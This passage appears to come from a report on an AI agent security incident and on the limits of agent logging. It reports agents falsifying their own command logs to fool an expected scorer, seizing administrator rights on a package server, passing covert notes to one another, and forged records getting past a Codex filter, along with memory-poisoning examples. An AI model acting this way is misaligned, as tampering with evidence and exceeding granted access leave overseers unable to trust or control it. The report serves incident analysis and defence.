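The falsified entries are the most serious of these problems. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, which gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, the log shows a different command from the one the agent ran.

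All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. However, its automated search missed some tampering that the investigators knew about, and a more careful forgery would be harder to detect. Shah and Kathrotia's records depend on the harness being trustworthy. It wasn't in this incident, because some agents gained control over part of the system that executed and reported their tool calls.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster running the package server, which probably let them edit or delete messages. METR saw only failed attempts to do so. It considers a significant change unlikely but can't rule one out. If OpenAI had stored a separate copy every day, only the messages posted after the last copy made before agents gained those rights would be in doubt.

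The investigators couldn't answer some questions from the records. For example, they don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time around the start of July 12.

The investigators also couldn't read everything, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart, and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. METR didn't catch the agents lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. An investigator who has the original logs may therefore still depend on a model's summary of them.

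### Signs that came before the attack

OpenAI's monitoring had picked up signs of the problem weeks earlier. According to OpenAI, agents in a training run began leaving notes for one another on the package server in May, and an internal team saw an agent using the server this way around May 26. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were also exchanging notes through the server. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

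An outage led to another alert on July 5. This time, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents set up the new board the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

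Responders correctly identified the message board in June, but OpenAI says its significance was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. A better detector would not have solved this problem. A policy forbidding any communication between these agents would have made the June finding a violation, without anyone having to judge how dangerous the messages were.

Activity on the server was also harder to attribute to a particular agent because many research workloads used the same credential to access it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the July outage.

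### What agent software records

Few operators could repeat METR's investigation, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Most have to rely on the logs their agent software keeps by default, and the labels in those logs can be misleading.

Claude Code and Codex insert a model-written summary as a user message after compaction, and Fei and colleagues found the same design in the code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI, OpenHands and LangChain. Someone reading the session later could easily mistake the summary for the user's own words. If harnesses labeled the summary correctly, text written by the agent could still appear as a user message, because a harness may load a project instruction file that way at the start of a session even if the agent can edit the file. Forged records that the researchers replayed through such files got past their version of a filter that OpenAI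 uses in Codex.

Logging of memory access has improved. Leong reports that the OpenTelemetry conventions, a shared standard for logging what software does, now give retrieval and memory operations their own event types, separate from tool calls. Common retrieval frameworks can log these events automatically.

In the invoice example, a record that the agent retrieved the entry could show that the line about account X was in its context when it paid. To trace the line to a supplier's web page, an investigator would also need the entry's identity, the inputs it came from and the authority of their source. Dash and colleagues say that current systems have no robust mechanism for tracking where stored entries came from. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, a trace in OpenTelemetry format located only about a tenth of the planted faults.

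### Why the number of reports is not a rate

To estimate how often agents are compromised, a researcher would need to know how many agents were at risk and how many compromises went unreported. Public cases provide neither. If every report were genuine, the number of reports would be

reports = N × c × d × p

where N is the number of agents, c is the share that are compromised, d is the share of those compromises that someone notices, and p is the share of noticed cases that someone makes public.

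Suppose 50 compromises are publicly reported among 200,000 agents. If half of all compromises are noticed and made public, there were 100 compromises and c is 0.05%. If only one in 200 becomes public, there were 10,000 and c is 5%. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 220,000 deployed OpenClaw agents, but knowing N doesn't help much to estimate c when d and p are unknown.

People probably also notice some kinds of compromise more often than others. Hugging Face had its own systems to inspect and a strong reason to investigate. A person whose assistant recommends a particular invoicing service has little reason to suspect anything, and may have forgotten clicking a summary button weeks before. A planted entry that no request has triggered yet produces no symptoms. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent attacks that were large, visible and harmful to someone outside the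 organisation running the agents.

Reports also include false alarms, so the number of complaints isn't a reliable minimum for the number of integrity failures. The messages on Discord and Instagram might have come from a compromised agent or from one with badly chosen permissions. Only confirmed cases can count towards a minimum, and many of these users didn't have the records needed to confirm one.
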